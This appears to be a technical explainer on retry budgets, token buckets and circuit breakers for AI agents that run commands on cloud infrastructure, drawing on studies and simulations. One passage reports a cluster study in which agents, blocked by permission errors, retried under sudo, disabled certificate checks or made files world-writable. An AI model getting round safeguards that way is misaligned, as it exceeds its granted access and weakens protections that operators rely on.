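# Circuit breakers and retry budgets for AI agents that run commands on live infrastructure

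## How an AI agent's command reaches a live system

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it requests an action, receives the result and selects the next action. A program called the harness sends the model its input, runs the tools it requests and returns the results. People first used agents mainly to write code, but now also use them to operate infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks and databases underneath a live service. In May 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, made generally available a server that lets agents such as Claude Code and Codex call more than 15,000 AWS operations. AWS said at the launch that the agents make these calls with the user's own credentials.

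Commands fail, often for reasons as dull as a dropped connection, and the usual response is a retry: a further attempt at an operation whose earlier attempt failed or gave no answer. Engineers have two standard ways to keep retries from getting out of hand. A circuit breaker is a component that refuses further calls once recent failures pass a threshold, then tests for recovery. A retry budget is a cap on retries, which an operator can set per operation, as a share of all requests, or as tokens that retries consume. ("Circuit breaker" is also the name of an unrelated technique for training models to refuse harmful output.)

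Engineers designed circuit breakers and retry budgets for ordinary programs that call other programs. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in network and IT operations, found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act on their own.

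### The route of a restart

Suppose nginx, a common web server, has stopped responding on one machine that a company rents from AWS. An engineer asks an agent to fix it, and the agent decides on a restart.

The model can act on a live system only by outputting a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with given arguments. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the conversation so far to the model, which returns either a final message to the user or a tool call. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Bolin's account has no separate branch for errors, so an error message is added to the conversation like any other output, and what happens next depends on how the model interprets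 it.

Some tools run on the engineer's computer, as Codex's shell tool does. Others sit behind a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to any harness over a shared protocol, commonly the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Codex sandboxes its shell tool but leaves MCP tools to enforce their own guardrails.

In this example the call goes to AWS's tool server. AWS's *Understanding the MCP Server tools* describes `call_aws`, which makes authenticated calls to AWS's programming interfaces (APIs), and `run_script`, which executes Python code the model has written. AWS recommends `run_script` for uses including multi-step workflows and retry logic. One `run_script` call can therefore run a loop that makes dozens of API calls, while the harness handles only one request and one result. If the work outlasts the call, the server returns a task ID, and the model can check on the work later with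 `get_tasks`.

The program that makes the API call normally uses a client library to send the request and handle errors. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the library classifies each error and, if it looks temporary, waits for a randomised interval that tends to grow before sending the request again, up to three attempts in total by default. The calling program receives only the final result, so a model that reads "request failed" may be seeing the third failure. AWS scheduled these rules to become the default in November 2026; the older behaviour differs between programming languages.

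The request now arrives at the control plane, the interfaces through which customers create, change or delete infrastructure, as opposed to the traffic that the infrastructure serves. The operation for running a command on a remote machine is `SendCommand`. The request specifies a template (there is one for shell commands), the command, here `systemctl restart nginx`, and the targets. The targets can be a single machine, a list of up to 50, or every machine with a given tag, which may mean thousands. The sample reply in AWS's *SendCommand* contains a command ID and the status "Pending", which means that AWS has accepted the restart but nothing has happened on the machine yet.

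The last step happens on the machine itself, in a program called SSM Agent. Despite its name, it is conventional software with no language model. It takes requests from the cloud service, runs them and sends back status information, as AWS's *Working with SSM Agent* describes. In this case it runs `systemctl`, which controls the systemd service manager (*systemctl(1)*). Systemd then stops the running nginx process and starts a new one. A safeguard against an unwanted restart has to act before systemd stops the old process.

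Other commands run on the cloud provider's systems. If the agent deletes a cloud database, the provider carries out the deletion, and the customer has no machine on which to intercept it. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) points out that client libraries, command-line tools, infrastructure-as-code (files that declare what should exist) and web consoles all sit on top of the same cloud APIs. An agent that switches from one to another still makes API calls. But an agent that already has a shell on the server can run `systemctl restart nginx` directly, without going through the tool server or the control plane.

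### What a failed command can mean

AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems* splits a request and its reply into eight steps, each of which can fail independently. The server changes its state at the fourth step, before it posts a reply for the network to deliver. What the caller should do next depends on which step failed, and the caller often cannot tell.

A transient failure may go away if the caller waits and repeats the request. For example, the control plane may return HTTP error 503 because it is briefly overloaded, or reject a request because the caller has sent too many. A permanent failure will recur as long as the request and its environment stay the same, for example because the credentials give no access to the machine or the request names a template that does not exist. AWS's client libraries return errors like "AccessDeniedException" immediately, with no retry. Unlike a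 library, an agent can rewrite the request or change the environment, so a permanent failure may prompt it to try something else.

An outcome is ambiguous when a timeout or error leaves the caller unable to tell whether the command took effect. The network may have lost the restart request, or it may have lost the reply after nginx restarted, and the caller receives no reply in either case. *Challenges with distributed systems* treats a timeout as "unknown", separate from both success and failure. The client libraries instead classify socket timeouts as transient errors and resend the request.

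A command's reported status does not always show whether it ran. AWS's *Understanding command statuses* explains that Run Command, the service behind `SendCommand`, assigns the status "DeliveryTimedOut" both when a command is not delivered and when the software on the machine sends no final response. In the second case, the command may well have run. Run Command can also report "Success" when a script did not run, either because a policy on a Windows machine blocked it but returned exit code zero or because the tag in the request matched no machines. An agent that relies on either status alone can repeat a command that worked or move on from one that never ran.

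Some operations are safe to repeat. Jena, in a draft for an internet standard, defines an idempotent operation as one that can be applied many times "without changing the result beyond the initial application". "Set the number of web servers to four" is idempotent, because a second request finds four servers and leaves them alone. "Add one web server" is not idempotent, because each repeated request adds another server. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency* warns that, in its container service, an error can arrive after a change has gone through, and retries then create more resources than the customer intended. Customers can prevent this with a client token, a form of idempotency key, which is an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries it out at most once. The `SendCommand` request has no field for such an identifier.

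A restart falls between the two. The end state is the same after one restart or five, with nginx running, but each restart interrupts whatever nginx was serving. An idempotent command can also do harm. Deleting a named database is idempotent because a second deletion finds nothing to delete, but the first deletion destroys the data even if it was a mistake.

### Agents and people on the same cluster

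Human operators also repeat commands, misread errors and delete the wrong thing. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with human operators on Harvard's FASRC production research cluster, which has over 1,740 compute machines. Between July 7 and August 1, 2026, 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs to the cluster's scheduler, the program that queues work and assigns it to machines. Users running coding agents made up 19.5% of the observed population but submitted 55.8% of the jobs.

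Agents and people share the same accounts on the cluster, so the researchers had to infer which of them issued each command. They combined scheduler records with observations of the login nodes, the shared machines from which users submit work. These observations came from a full snapshot every five minutes and a monitor that scanned the process table five times a second. The researchers counted a process as agent-driven if it descended from a known agent harness, counted it as human-driven if it descended from an interactive terminal with no agent above it, and excluded all other processes.

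| Measure | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Median commands per minute | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Median time to resubmit a job after inspecting and editing | 16.3 min | 30.1 min |
| Resubmissions within 10 minutes | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Median gap after cancelling a job | 3.2 min | 32.5 min |
| Scheduler queries per submitted job | 3.18 | 1.87 |
| `rm -f` (delete files without asking), total | 23,655 | 5,458 |
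| `rm -f`, per user who issued it | 100.7 | 17.8 |
| Process-kill commands, total | 5,612 | 24 |
| Process-kill commands, per user who issued one | 40.1 | 3.0 |

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that agent users and human users are different populations. People who adopt coding agents may already have been the ones who ran the most experiments, in which case some of the gap existed before the agents came. The study therefore cannot show what would happen if the same person switched. Its monitor, which scanned five times a second, also missed very short processes. Zheng and colleagues think this should not bias the results, which seems a little generous, since such a scan is more likely to miss a quick command than a slow one. Agents issue many quick commands, such as reading a few lines of a file, so if anything the true difference in command rates is probably larger. The data also come from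 a research cluster, so the figures don't measure rates for agents that operate a bank's servers.

With those reservations, agents issue commands much faster than people do. The median human rate is about one command every six minutes, and an agent at its median rate issues around 21 in that time. Working slowly tends to limit retries, because someone whose command fails usually looks at the screen before typing it again. Agents remove much of that pause, so an operator who wants it back has to build it in.

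Zheng and colleagues interpret much of the cancelling and resubmitting as trial runs rather than retries: an agent launches a job to test a script, looks at the early output, cancels the job and revises the script. Where the study can isolate a real failure, agents did better than people. After a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with an unchanged memory request only 3% of the time, against 40% for humans. At least for this kind of error, agents more often change something and try again than repeat the same failing command, which makes the repeated attempts harder to catch by counting identical failures.

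Some of the changes weaken safeguards. When agents met obstacles such as permission errors, the researchers saw them retry under `sudo` (which runs a command with administrator rights), switch off certificate checks, or open a file's permissions to everyone.

Agents often wait for a job by polling the scheduler in a tight loop, which adds load without changing anything. Among high-volume users, agents made up to 14 times as many queries per job as humans did. Each query succeeds, so a limit that counts only failures would let all of them through.

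The deletion and kill counts need the most care because they are per user, not per command, so greater activity could explain much of the difference. The study also does not report how many of these commands did damage, and most were presumably routine cleanup. The count of 24 human process kills looks low partly because a person at a terminal usually stops a program with a keystroke, which leaves no kill command for a monitor to record. The error rate for `rm -rf $VAR/`, a command that deletes a whole directory tree, is harder to explain away. In 3.5% of its uses, the variable was unset, which reduces the path to "/", the root of the entire file system. Only the user's permissions and any system protections then limit what the command deletes.

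When a session ends, agents also lose what they learned in it. Among agent users who had failures, 57% had at least one that recurred in the same way on a separate occasion, a median of 9.1 hours later. In 95% of cases, the repeat came from a different process. A retry counter kept within a single session would restart from zero with each new session.

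## Retry budgets: how extra attempts multiply and how they are capped

### How three attempts become 27

Suppose an agent requests a restart of nginx while the control plane is rejecting everything with error 503. The client library makes three attempts and then reports a failure. If the harness runs a failing tool call up to three times, that makes nine requests. If the agent then requests the same restart twice more, the total comes to 27, although no single layer made more than three attempts. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, gives the general rule that the worst-case number of requests is the product of the attempts at every layer.

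Not every agent has all three layers. Codex passes a tool's error straight to the model, so the total would be nine attempts. But a model can write a script with its own retry loop, and a loop of three attempts brings the total back to 27.

The full 27 requests go out only if everything fails. If each request instead fails independently with probability *p*, the expected number of requests per intended command is

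1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*²⁶ = (1 − *p*²⁷) / (1 − *p*)

This comes to 1.1 requests when 10% of them fail, 2 when half fail, 9.4 when 90% fail and 27 when all fail. The extra layers add little traffic when failures are rare, which is probably why people leave them in place, but they add the most when the service can least handle it. Real failures also cluster, so during an outage a caller tends to see nearly all of its requests fail, not a random tenth of them.

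*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes this kind of multiplication in a working harness on card F1, one of 30 "cards" that each cover a decision harness builders must make and give a testable rule. Three parts of a harness can detect a failed request to the model provider: the code that sends the request, the loop that runs the agent's turn, and the branch that handles a stalled reply. If each one retries independently, the waits add up to tens of minutes.

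Crewroom, the harness that Joshi built, makes three attempts in each of six rounds, with a wait between rounds. Joshi placed a relay in front of the provider and had it answer every request with an overload error. Crewroom sent 18 requests over about 260 seconds before stopping, with nearly the same timing in all three runs.

The card's rule has two parts. First, the total time and the total attempts spent on one failure must each have a stated limit, and retries must stop when either limit is reached. Second, no layer may retry a failure that another layer has already retried. Crewroom passes the first part but fails the second. In one of the designs on the card, a single function makes the whole decision. It takes the type of error, the attempts so far, the time elapsed and whether a person is watching, and returns one action.

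Two limits on the same failure can also mislead the person watching. Crewroom's screen showed a stop time based on a ten-minute deadline, but the cap on waiting rounds ended the attempt about five minutes earlier. All of this evidence comes from one harness, tested by its own builder. The 18 requests went to a model provider, so they did not repeat any command on a server.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

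One agent's 27 requests would strain few services, but many callers retrying at once can be dangerous. Google gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the callers send those again a second later on top of the usual traffic, so the server receives 10,200 and rejects 200. The next second, it receives 10,300. If rejecting requests uses a lot of the server's resources, or if the server starts to crash, reducing the original demand to 9,000 requests a second may not end the problem.

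A metastable failure persists after its trigger has gone because a feedback loop in the system sustains it. Bronson and colleagues describe these failures in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), drawing on years of operating large systems. In a passage that Brooker (2021) quotes, they argue that the loop, rather than the trigger, is the root cause, since many triggers can lead to the same stuck state.

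Retries are the standard example of such a loop. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives figures for a service that can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. A brief disturbance delays its replies past the callers' timeout, so every caller sends its request again and the load rises to 560. The service can't keep up, so its replies stay late, the callers keep timing out and retrying, and the load remains at 560 even after the disturbance ends.

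As a rough test, a service is sure to recover unaided only if its normal load multiplied by the maximum number of attempts per request fits within its capacity. For a service that can handle 300 attempts a second, the limit on normal load is 150 requests a second with two attempts per request, 100 with three, and 11 with 27. A service above its limit may still recover from a small disturbance, because not every caller will time out.

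In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that can process 35 requests per time step and receives 30. Clients resend any unanswered request every four steps. The system recovered after a small surge in demand. After a larger one, the backlog grew without limit and useful replies collapsed, even though demand had returned to 30, because the server was spending its capacity on retries of requests it had already answered. They say that limiting retries would not remove the problem by itself. They found that it could be removed either by making callers wait longer after each failure or by having the server process first attempts before retries. They prefer the second because it adds no delay.

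*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures and studied 22 of them from 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the 22. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and in over 55% of cases engineers recovered by shedding load, for example by dropping requests. At least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade were metastable failures. Many of the reports gave little detail, so the researchers used their own judgement about what counted, and the sample contains only incidents severe enough to be reported publicly. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastability as rare among failures in general but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

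Operators often accept the risk because spare capacity is expensive. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second, and a cache in front of it answers 90% of all requests, so the operator can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database receives up to ten times what it can handle.

A control plane can get stuck in this way too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage that began with a fault in a database service's address records. AWS restored the records at 2:25 AM. The system that manages the physical servers behind Amazon's rented machines then tried to reconnect to all of them, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers limited incoming work and began restarting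 hosts at 4:14, and the system had reconnected to every server by 5:28, three hours after AWS restored the records.

During those hours, customers who tried to launch a machine received errors such as "insufficient capacity". An agent that read this message could reasonably have decided to retry or request a different machine, but neither would have helped the control plane.

### Waiting between attempts

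The oldest remedy is to wait before retrying. Exponential backoff makes each wait longer than the last, for example one second, then two, then four. Jitter adds randomness to each wait. Without it, a thousand callers that fail at the same time also retry at the same time after each wait. In the sample settings of gRPC, a widely used library for calls between programs, jitter changes a first wait of 100 milliseconds to a random one between 80 and 120.

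According to a Google incident report reproduced by Ventrata, a customer, many copies of a program called Service Control restarted at around the same time in Google's larger regions in June 2025. The program had no randomised exponential backoff, so the copies overloaded the database they all needed at startup. Full recovery in one region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

In *What is Backoff For?*, AWS engineer Marc Brooker writes that backoff "is only valuable in the long term if it reduces total work". During a short spike, backoff moves requests to a quieter moment. During a long overload there may be no quieter moment, and whether backoff helps depends on what callers do while they wait. A website's million independent visitors keep arriving at the same rate, because new visitors don't know that others have backed off. A small group of workers that each handle one job at a time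 do send less, because a waiting worker can't start its next job.

In the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, backoff alone cured the failure because the server had spare capacity after the surge. The simulated server has room for 35 requests and receives 30 new ones, so it can handle postponed retries later. Brooker's point is consistent with this result because it concerns an overload that continues, which leaves no spare capacity for retries.

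An agent that waits for each result before its next tool call behaves like Brooker's workers. If the client library waits 20 seconds, AWS's maximum, the agent is idle for that time, so backoff should work unusually well on a single agent. It works less well once the agent starts background tasks or writes a script that makes many calls in parallel, since each call can fail and retry while the others continue. Backoff also doesn't limit the total number of attempts, so an operator needs a budget to do that.

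### Caps per request and per client

The simplest retry budget limits the number of attempts for each request. Google's *Handling Overload* sets the limit at three because Google spreads requests over many servers. If a request has reached an overloaded server three times, the whole datacentre is probably overloaded.

A cap of three attempts per request still lets traffic nearly triple when a datacentre rejects most requests. Google therefore adds a per-client ratio, which lets a client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. This limits the worst case to about 1.1 times the original load. The ratio blocks few retries when only a few servers are overloaded, because few requests then need one.

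Google also allows only the layer directly above a failure to retry in a deep stack of services. Suppose service A calls service B, which sends a request to a database, and the database rejects it. B may try again. If B gives up, it returns an error that means "overloaded; don't retry", and A has to report the failure or make do with a partial answer. In the nginx restart example, the client library may still make its three attempts, but the harness and the model may not add more, so 27 requests become 3.

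The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a service. Engineers can write Service A to obey the error, but a model receives the error as text in its conversation and may well request the restart again. The harness can enforce the rule only by refusing the second tool call. It must still allow useful corrections, such as a new request that names the right machine after the first request named the wrong one.

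For the same reason, the library's own caps limit only some of the repeated attempts. When the model repeats a restart, the library treats the new call as a first attempt, so it starts its count at zero again and records one more ordinary request in any ratio it keeps. Google uses another safeguard that has the same weakness. Each request carries a count of earlier attempts, and servers that receive many high counts tell callers not to retry. A restart that the model requests for the third time would arrive with a count of zero.

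### The token bucket

A token bucket lets a client retry after occasional failures but limits retries when failures persist. The bucket starts full, loses tokens with each retry and regains a smaller amount with each success. Here is a version that holds up to 5 tokens, removes 1 per retry, adds 0.1 per success and caps each request at three attempts.

```
tokens = 5                          # shared by all of this client's operations

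run(operation):
    result  = send(operation)       # a first attempt costs nothing
    retries = 0
    while result is a temporary failure
          and retries < 2
          and tokens >= 1:
        tokens  = tokens - 1
        wait(backoff with jitter)
        result  = send(operation)
        retries = retries + 1
    if result is a success:
        tokens = min(5, tokens + 0.1)
    return result
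```

Suppose that a service goes down completely, the client starts ten operations during the outage, and the service then recovers.

| Operations | What happens | Requests sent | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails three times | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Fails three times | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Fails twice, then the bucket is empty | 2 | 0 |
| 4 to 10 | Each fails once, with no retry | 7 | 0 |
| 11 to 20 | Service is back; each succeeds at once | 10 | 1 |
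| 21 | Fails once, then succeeds on the retry | 2 | 0.1 |

During the outage the client sends 15 requests where the cap of three alone would have allowed 30. The saving grows with the length of the outage, because after the fifth retry every further operation costs one request instead of three. Afterwards the client needs ten successes to earn each new retry and 50 to refill the bucket. (Real code should count in whole tenths. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, ten additions of 0.1 to zero come to slightly less than 1, and the check would refuse the retry.)

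Published settings vary in how quickly they react. gRPC's sample configuration has ten tokens and the same reward of 0.1, but it deducts a token for every failure, including a failed first attempt, and pauses retries when the count falls below half. AWS's bucket holds 500 tokens. A retry removes 14, or 5 if the service rejected the request for exceeding a rate limit, and an operation that succeeds without a retry adds 1. A full bucket therefore allows 35 ordinary retries, after which the client needs 14 operations that succeed without a retry for each further one. AWS's developers expect the change to return errors sooner during prolonged outages and to free connections that would otherwise wait on retries that are unlikely to succeed.

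Brooker's *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* simulates 100 independent clients calling a service that fails at random. It compares four strategies: no retries, up to three retries, a token bucket, and a circuit breaker that blocks retries but lets first attempts through.

Allowing three retries gave the best success rate but added by far the most load, with total requests reaching four times the normal number when everything failed. The token bucket performed almost as well as three retries at low failure rates, and well above a 10% failure rate it added roughly one retry for every ten requests. The circuit breaker added no load at high failure rates, but it switches between retrying and not retrying. It tripped at about half the failure rate Brooker had expected, because each client estimated the failure rate from its own small sample.

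Brooker doesn't pick an overall winner. The bucket behaves more smoothly but adds some extra load during an outage. The simulation uses a fixed failure rate regardless of load, so it shows how much traffic each strategy adds but not whether an already overloaded service would recover.

As described earlier, a token bucket inside the client library can't recognise calls that the harness or the model repeats. In the example with 27 requests, the harness and the model together call the library nine times. All nine count as first attempts and use no tokens. The library could then add 18 retries, but a full bucket of five tokens allows only five, so the total falls from 27 to 14. To reduce it further, an operator has to count repeated tool calls in the harness, or somewhere else that can recognise them as repeats.

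### Budgets for a slow caller

Retry ratios were designed for busy services. A service that sends 1,000 requests a second sends 120,000 in two minutes, so a 10% ratio allows about 12,000 retries, and a single retry hardly affects the total. Zheng and colleagues measured a median of 3.53 commands a minute from the agents on the Harvard cluster. That is about seven commands in two minutes, so a single retry among them is 14%. If the client calculates the ratio over one minute, 10% of three or four commands is less than one retry, and a strict rule would never let the agent retry anything.

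The real situation is probably worse, because the 3.53 commands include reading files and other harmless work, so fewer of them change infrastructure. Google notes a similar weakness in a related technique, in which clients hold back requests when a server has recently rejected many of them. It may not work well for clients that send requests infrequently, because they have too little information about the state of the server.

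*GEP-3388*, an experimental Gateway API proposal for routing traffic in Kubernetes (a common system for running software on clusters), offers a partial fix for ratio budgets. It combines a percentage with a minimum number of retries that callers may always make. For an agent, the minimum nearly always sets the limit, so the budget is a fixed count for most purposes. That count needs to be small. Google's example of a fixed allowance, 60 retries a minute for one process, is 17 times the median agent's entire command rate and would almost never stop a single agent.

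A token bucket suits a slow caller better because it doesn't depend on a recent window. The bucket in the example gives an agent five retries right away. If the agent then runs 3.53 commands a minute and all of them succeed, it gains another retry every 2.8 minutes and refills the bucket in about 14 minutes. That seems a sensible pace for a program that restarts services, though nobody appears to have tested which settings work best for agents.

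Adding tokens for successful commands needs more care with agents than with services, because agents poll a lot and polls nearly always succeed. Ten successful checks on the status of a job would give the agent one token, which it could use to retry a deletion. An operator can prevent this by keeping separate buckets for commands that read and commands that change something, or by adding tokens only for successful changes.

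### Testing a retry budget on an overloaded model server

The most detailed recent experiment on retry budgets tested the servers that run language models. An agent depends on such a server at every step, because it calls a model to decide what to do next. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (November 2026), Zhang and Wang overloaded vLLM, a program that serves models from graphics processors, and measured what made it recover. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single H100 processor and repeated the main tests on two other models.

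Capacity, measured before the runs, was about 2.8 calls a second, each with a prompt of around 12,000 tokens. In each run, calls arrived at 0.6 times capacity for two minutes, then at 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then at 0.6 again for 12 minutes. The simulated client gave up on any attempt after 120 seconds. With retries on, it tried up to three more times, waiting between 0.25 and 3 seconds before each.

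This outcome follows from the arithmetic in the previous sections. Calls arriving at 0.6 times capacity, with four attempts each, produce a load of 2.4 times capacity. The surge also left a backlog of about 182 seconds of work, which was longer than the client would wait.

Zhang and Wang also ran tests with cancellation on and off. With it off, vLLM keeps working on a reply after the client has given up. With it on, a proxy (a program that passes calls between client and server) closes the connection to vLLM, which then stops working on the reply. Cancellation looks like the obvious fix because it removes work that nobody is waiting for.

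| Retries | Cancellation | Calls after the surge that received a reply | Time until service recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72.4–74.8% | 480–540 s |
| Off | On | 89.0–91.4% | 360 s |
| On | Off | 0% | Not within 12 minutes |
| On | On | 13.3–15.2% | Not within 12 minutes |

With retries on and cancellation off, vLLM completed work at more than 95% of its capacity, but none of the calls that arrived after the surge got an answer in time, a failure that a dashboard showing only how busy the server was would have missed.

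Cancellation failed because the queue held about 120 seconds' worth of attempts, so an attempt reached the front just as its client was about to give up. Retries that vLLM did start typically began less than half a second before their deadline. The client then gave up, vLLM dropped the work, and the next retry joined the back of the queue. Between 79% and 85% of the prompt tokens vLLM processed belonged to attempts it later abandoned. vLLM's built-in count of prompt tokens missed a third to half of the total because it records a prompt only once the reply begins.

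Recovery also depended on the size of the surge. After a milder surge of 1.5 times capacity, all three models recovered even with retries on. At 2 times capacity, two recovered and one did not, though Zhang and Wang ran each of these cases only once.

They then tried two controls at the proxy, with cancellation off. The first was a retry budget that followed Google's advice, so the proxy refused a retry if it would take retries above 10% of first attempts over the last 60 seconds. The second was coalescing, in which the proxy detects a retry of a call that vLLM is still working on and connects it to that work instead of starting again. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where "later calls" are those that arrived at least two minutes after the surge ended.

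| Control | Later calls answered within 120 s | Later calls answered within 14 min | Calls made during the surge answered within 14 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50.9–53.2% |
| Retry budget | 77.5–82.0% | 81.6–85.1% | 51.0–54.4% |
| Coalescing | 83.0–89.5% | 100% | 100% |

The retry budget and coalescing each restored service on all three models. The budget refused about 94% of retries, but it did not help the calls caught in the surge, about half of which never received a reply. A retry budget protects the service and later callers, but some of the callers already waiting fail as a result. Coalescing answered every call, though nearly half of the surge calls waited more than 120 seconds.

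Some combinations of controls had unexpected effects. When Zhang and Wang combined immediate cancellation with coalescing, service no longer recovered, because vLLM had already dropped the work that a retry could have joined. Delaying cancellation by ten seconds fixed this. Adding cancellation to the budget raised the share of later calls answered within 120 seconds from about 82% to over 99%. The order of checks also mattered. When the proxy applied the budget before looking for work in progress, more than half of the retries it refused could have joined a reply that vLLM was already producing.

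Zhang and Wang used one version of vLLM, one type of processor and artificial prompts. Their client sent new calls on schedule without waiting for answers to earlier ones. This resembles many independent callers more closely than it resembles a few agents that each wait for one step to finish before starting the next.

The experiment supports retry budgets as protection against overload, but it tests calls to a model server, not infrastructure commands. A repeated model call only wastes processor time, while a repeated "add one web server" command leaves an extra server running. A 10% retry budget would allow that repeat as long as retries were rare. Cancellation differs even more, because nothing remains of a half-written reply that vLLM drops, while cancelling a command halfway through a group of machines leaves some changed and others unchanged.

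## Circuit breakers: when calls are refused and when they resume

A retry budget limits repeated attempts but still lets every new command through, even during an outage. A circuit breaker also refuses new commands once enough recent ones have failed. Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007) with popularising the pattern. Brooker's *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* says Nygard may not have been the first to describe it.

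Circuit breakers were originally meant mainly to protect the caller. When a service stops answering, each call to it waits for a timeout, and the waiting calls hold memory, threads and connections that other work needs. In an example from Shopify, the e-commerce company, a worker process that normally handles five requests a second handles only one every two seconds when its requests have to wait for a dead service to time out. An open breaker returns an error immediately, so the worker can move on and the failing service receives less traffic. Engineers at Slack put breakers in the software that coordinates the company's automated builds and tests, so that it stops sending requests to a failed system.

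An agent that runs one command at a time has few threads to exhaust, so a circuit breaker helps mainly by pausing its commands to a system in trouble. A refusal is also clearer than a timeout, because the agent knows the command was never sent.

### The three states

While the breaker is closed, it passes every command to the target and counts failures. Once the failures reach a threshold, the breaker opens and refuses every command. After a set time it becomes half-open and lets one or a few real commands through as a test. If the test succeeds, the breaker closes and clears its count. If the test fails, the breaker opens again and the timer restarts.

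The circuit breaker in Fowler's sample code opens after five timeouts in a row, and any success resets the count to zero. The version below uses the same rule with a threshold of three and stays open for 60 seconds.

```
state    = closed
failures = 0

run(command):
    if state is open:
        if less than 60 seconds have passed since opened_at:
            refuse the command          # nothing is sent
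        state = half-open               # this command is the test

    result = send(command)

    if result is a success:
        state    = closed
        failures = 0
    else if result suggests that the target is in trouble:
        failures = failures + 1
        if state is half-open or failures >= 3:
            state     = open
            opened_at = now
    return result                       # other errors change nothing
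```

The code is written for an agent that runs one command at a time. If the agent runs several at once, the breaker must hold back the others while a test is in progress. It also must not let late failures from earlier commands repeatedly extend the open period, a mistake that AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* warns about.

Suppose the control plane rejects every call for two and a half minutes while an agent tries to restart nginx. The agent repeats the command every 17 seconds, the median interval Zheng and colleagues measured on the Harvard cluster.

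| Time | The restart command | Breaker afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Sent, error 503 | Closed, 1 failure |
| 0:17 | Sent, error 503 | Closed, 2 failures |
| 0:34 | Sent, error 503 | Open |
| 0:51, 1:08, 1:25 | Refused | Open |
| 1:42 | Sent as a test, error 503 | Open |
| 1:59, 2:16, 2:33 | Refused | Open |
| 2:50 | Sent as a test, succeeds | Closed |

With the breaker, the agent sends four failing commands and succeeds at 2:50. Without it, the agent would have sent nine failing commands and succeeded 17 seconds earlier, at 2:33. If the client library tries each failing command three times, the control plane receives 13 requests with the breaker and 28 without it.

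Here the breaker sits outside the client library, so three failed attempts count as one failure. SmallRye's *Circuit Breaker* describes a Java library whose breaker counts each retry as a separate call. With that breaker, a threshold of three would be reached during the first restart, and the breaker would open. Depending on its settings, the library may also retry calls that the breaker has refused, which achieves nothing while the breaker is open. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* advises stopping retries when the breaker indicates a lasting fault.

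### Failures in a row or a failure rate

Counting consecutive failures is simple, but a busy service may fail half its calls for an hour without many failures in a row, so many breakers use a failure rate instead. The *CircuitBreaker* documentation for Resilience4j, a widely used Java library, describes a breaker that tracks the last 100 outcomes and opens when at least 50% are failures. An operator can also choose a window measured in seconds.

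A rate based on only a few calls is unreliable, so these breakers also require a minimum number of calls. The table compares the defaults in Resilience4j with those for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, from Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025). The last column shows a breaker for agents' calls to a model provider, which Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues built into a proxy (*HIVEMIND*, 2026).

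| Default | Java library | .NET library | Agent proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate that opens the breaker | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Minimum calls | 100 | 100 within 30 s | 20 |
| Time open before a test | 60 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| Time for an agent at 3.53 commands a minute to reach the minimum | 28 min | Never | 6 min |

With the Java defaults, every command an agent runs could fail for 28 minutes before the breaker can open. If an outage begins after a long-running agent has had 100 successful commands in a row, the next 50 must fail before the failure rate reaches 50%, which takes about 14 minutes.

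The .NET breaker would never open, because the median agent issues about two commands in 30 seconds. Microsoft recommends tuning a breaker until more than half of its time windows contain enough calls. It also says that a service with less than one request a second has too little traffic to justify a breaker. But an agent can write a script that sends 100 API requests in 30 seconds, and a rate-based breaker that counts each request could stop it.

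For the agent's own commands, a short run of failures makes a better trigger. The worry is that bad luck will open the breaker when nothing is wrong. If each command fails independently with probability *p*, the expected number of commands before *k* failures in a row is

(1 − *pᵏ*) / (*pᵏ*(1 − *p*))

At 3.53 commands a minute, this gives the following average times.

| Commands that fail | Until three failures in a row | Until five in a row |
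|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 days | 170 years |
| 10% | 5 hours | 22 days |
| 50% | 4 minutes | 18 minutes |

*Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) found error rates between 1.7% and 2.2% for the shell commands of three agents. Those agents were only reading code repositories, and commands that change a live system probably fail more often. Even at a 10% error rate, a threshold of three would interrupt a continuously running agent only a few times a day. Failures cluster in practice, so interruptions would be more frequent than the table shows, but a cluster is often a good reason to stop.

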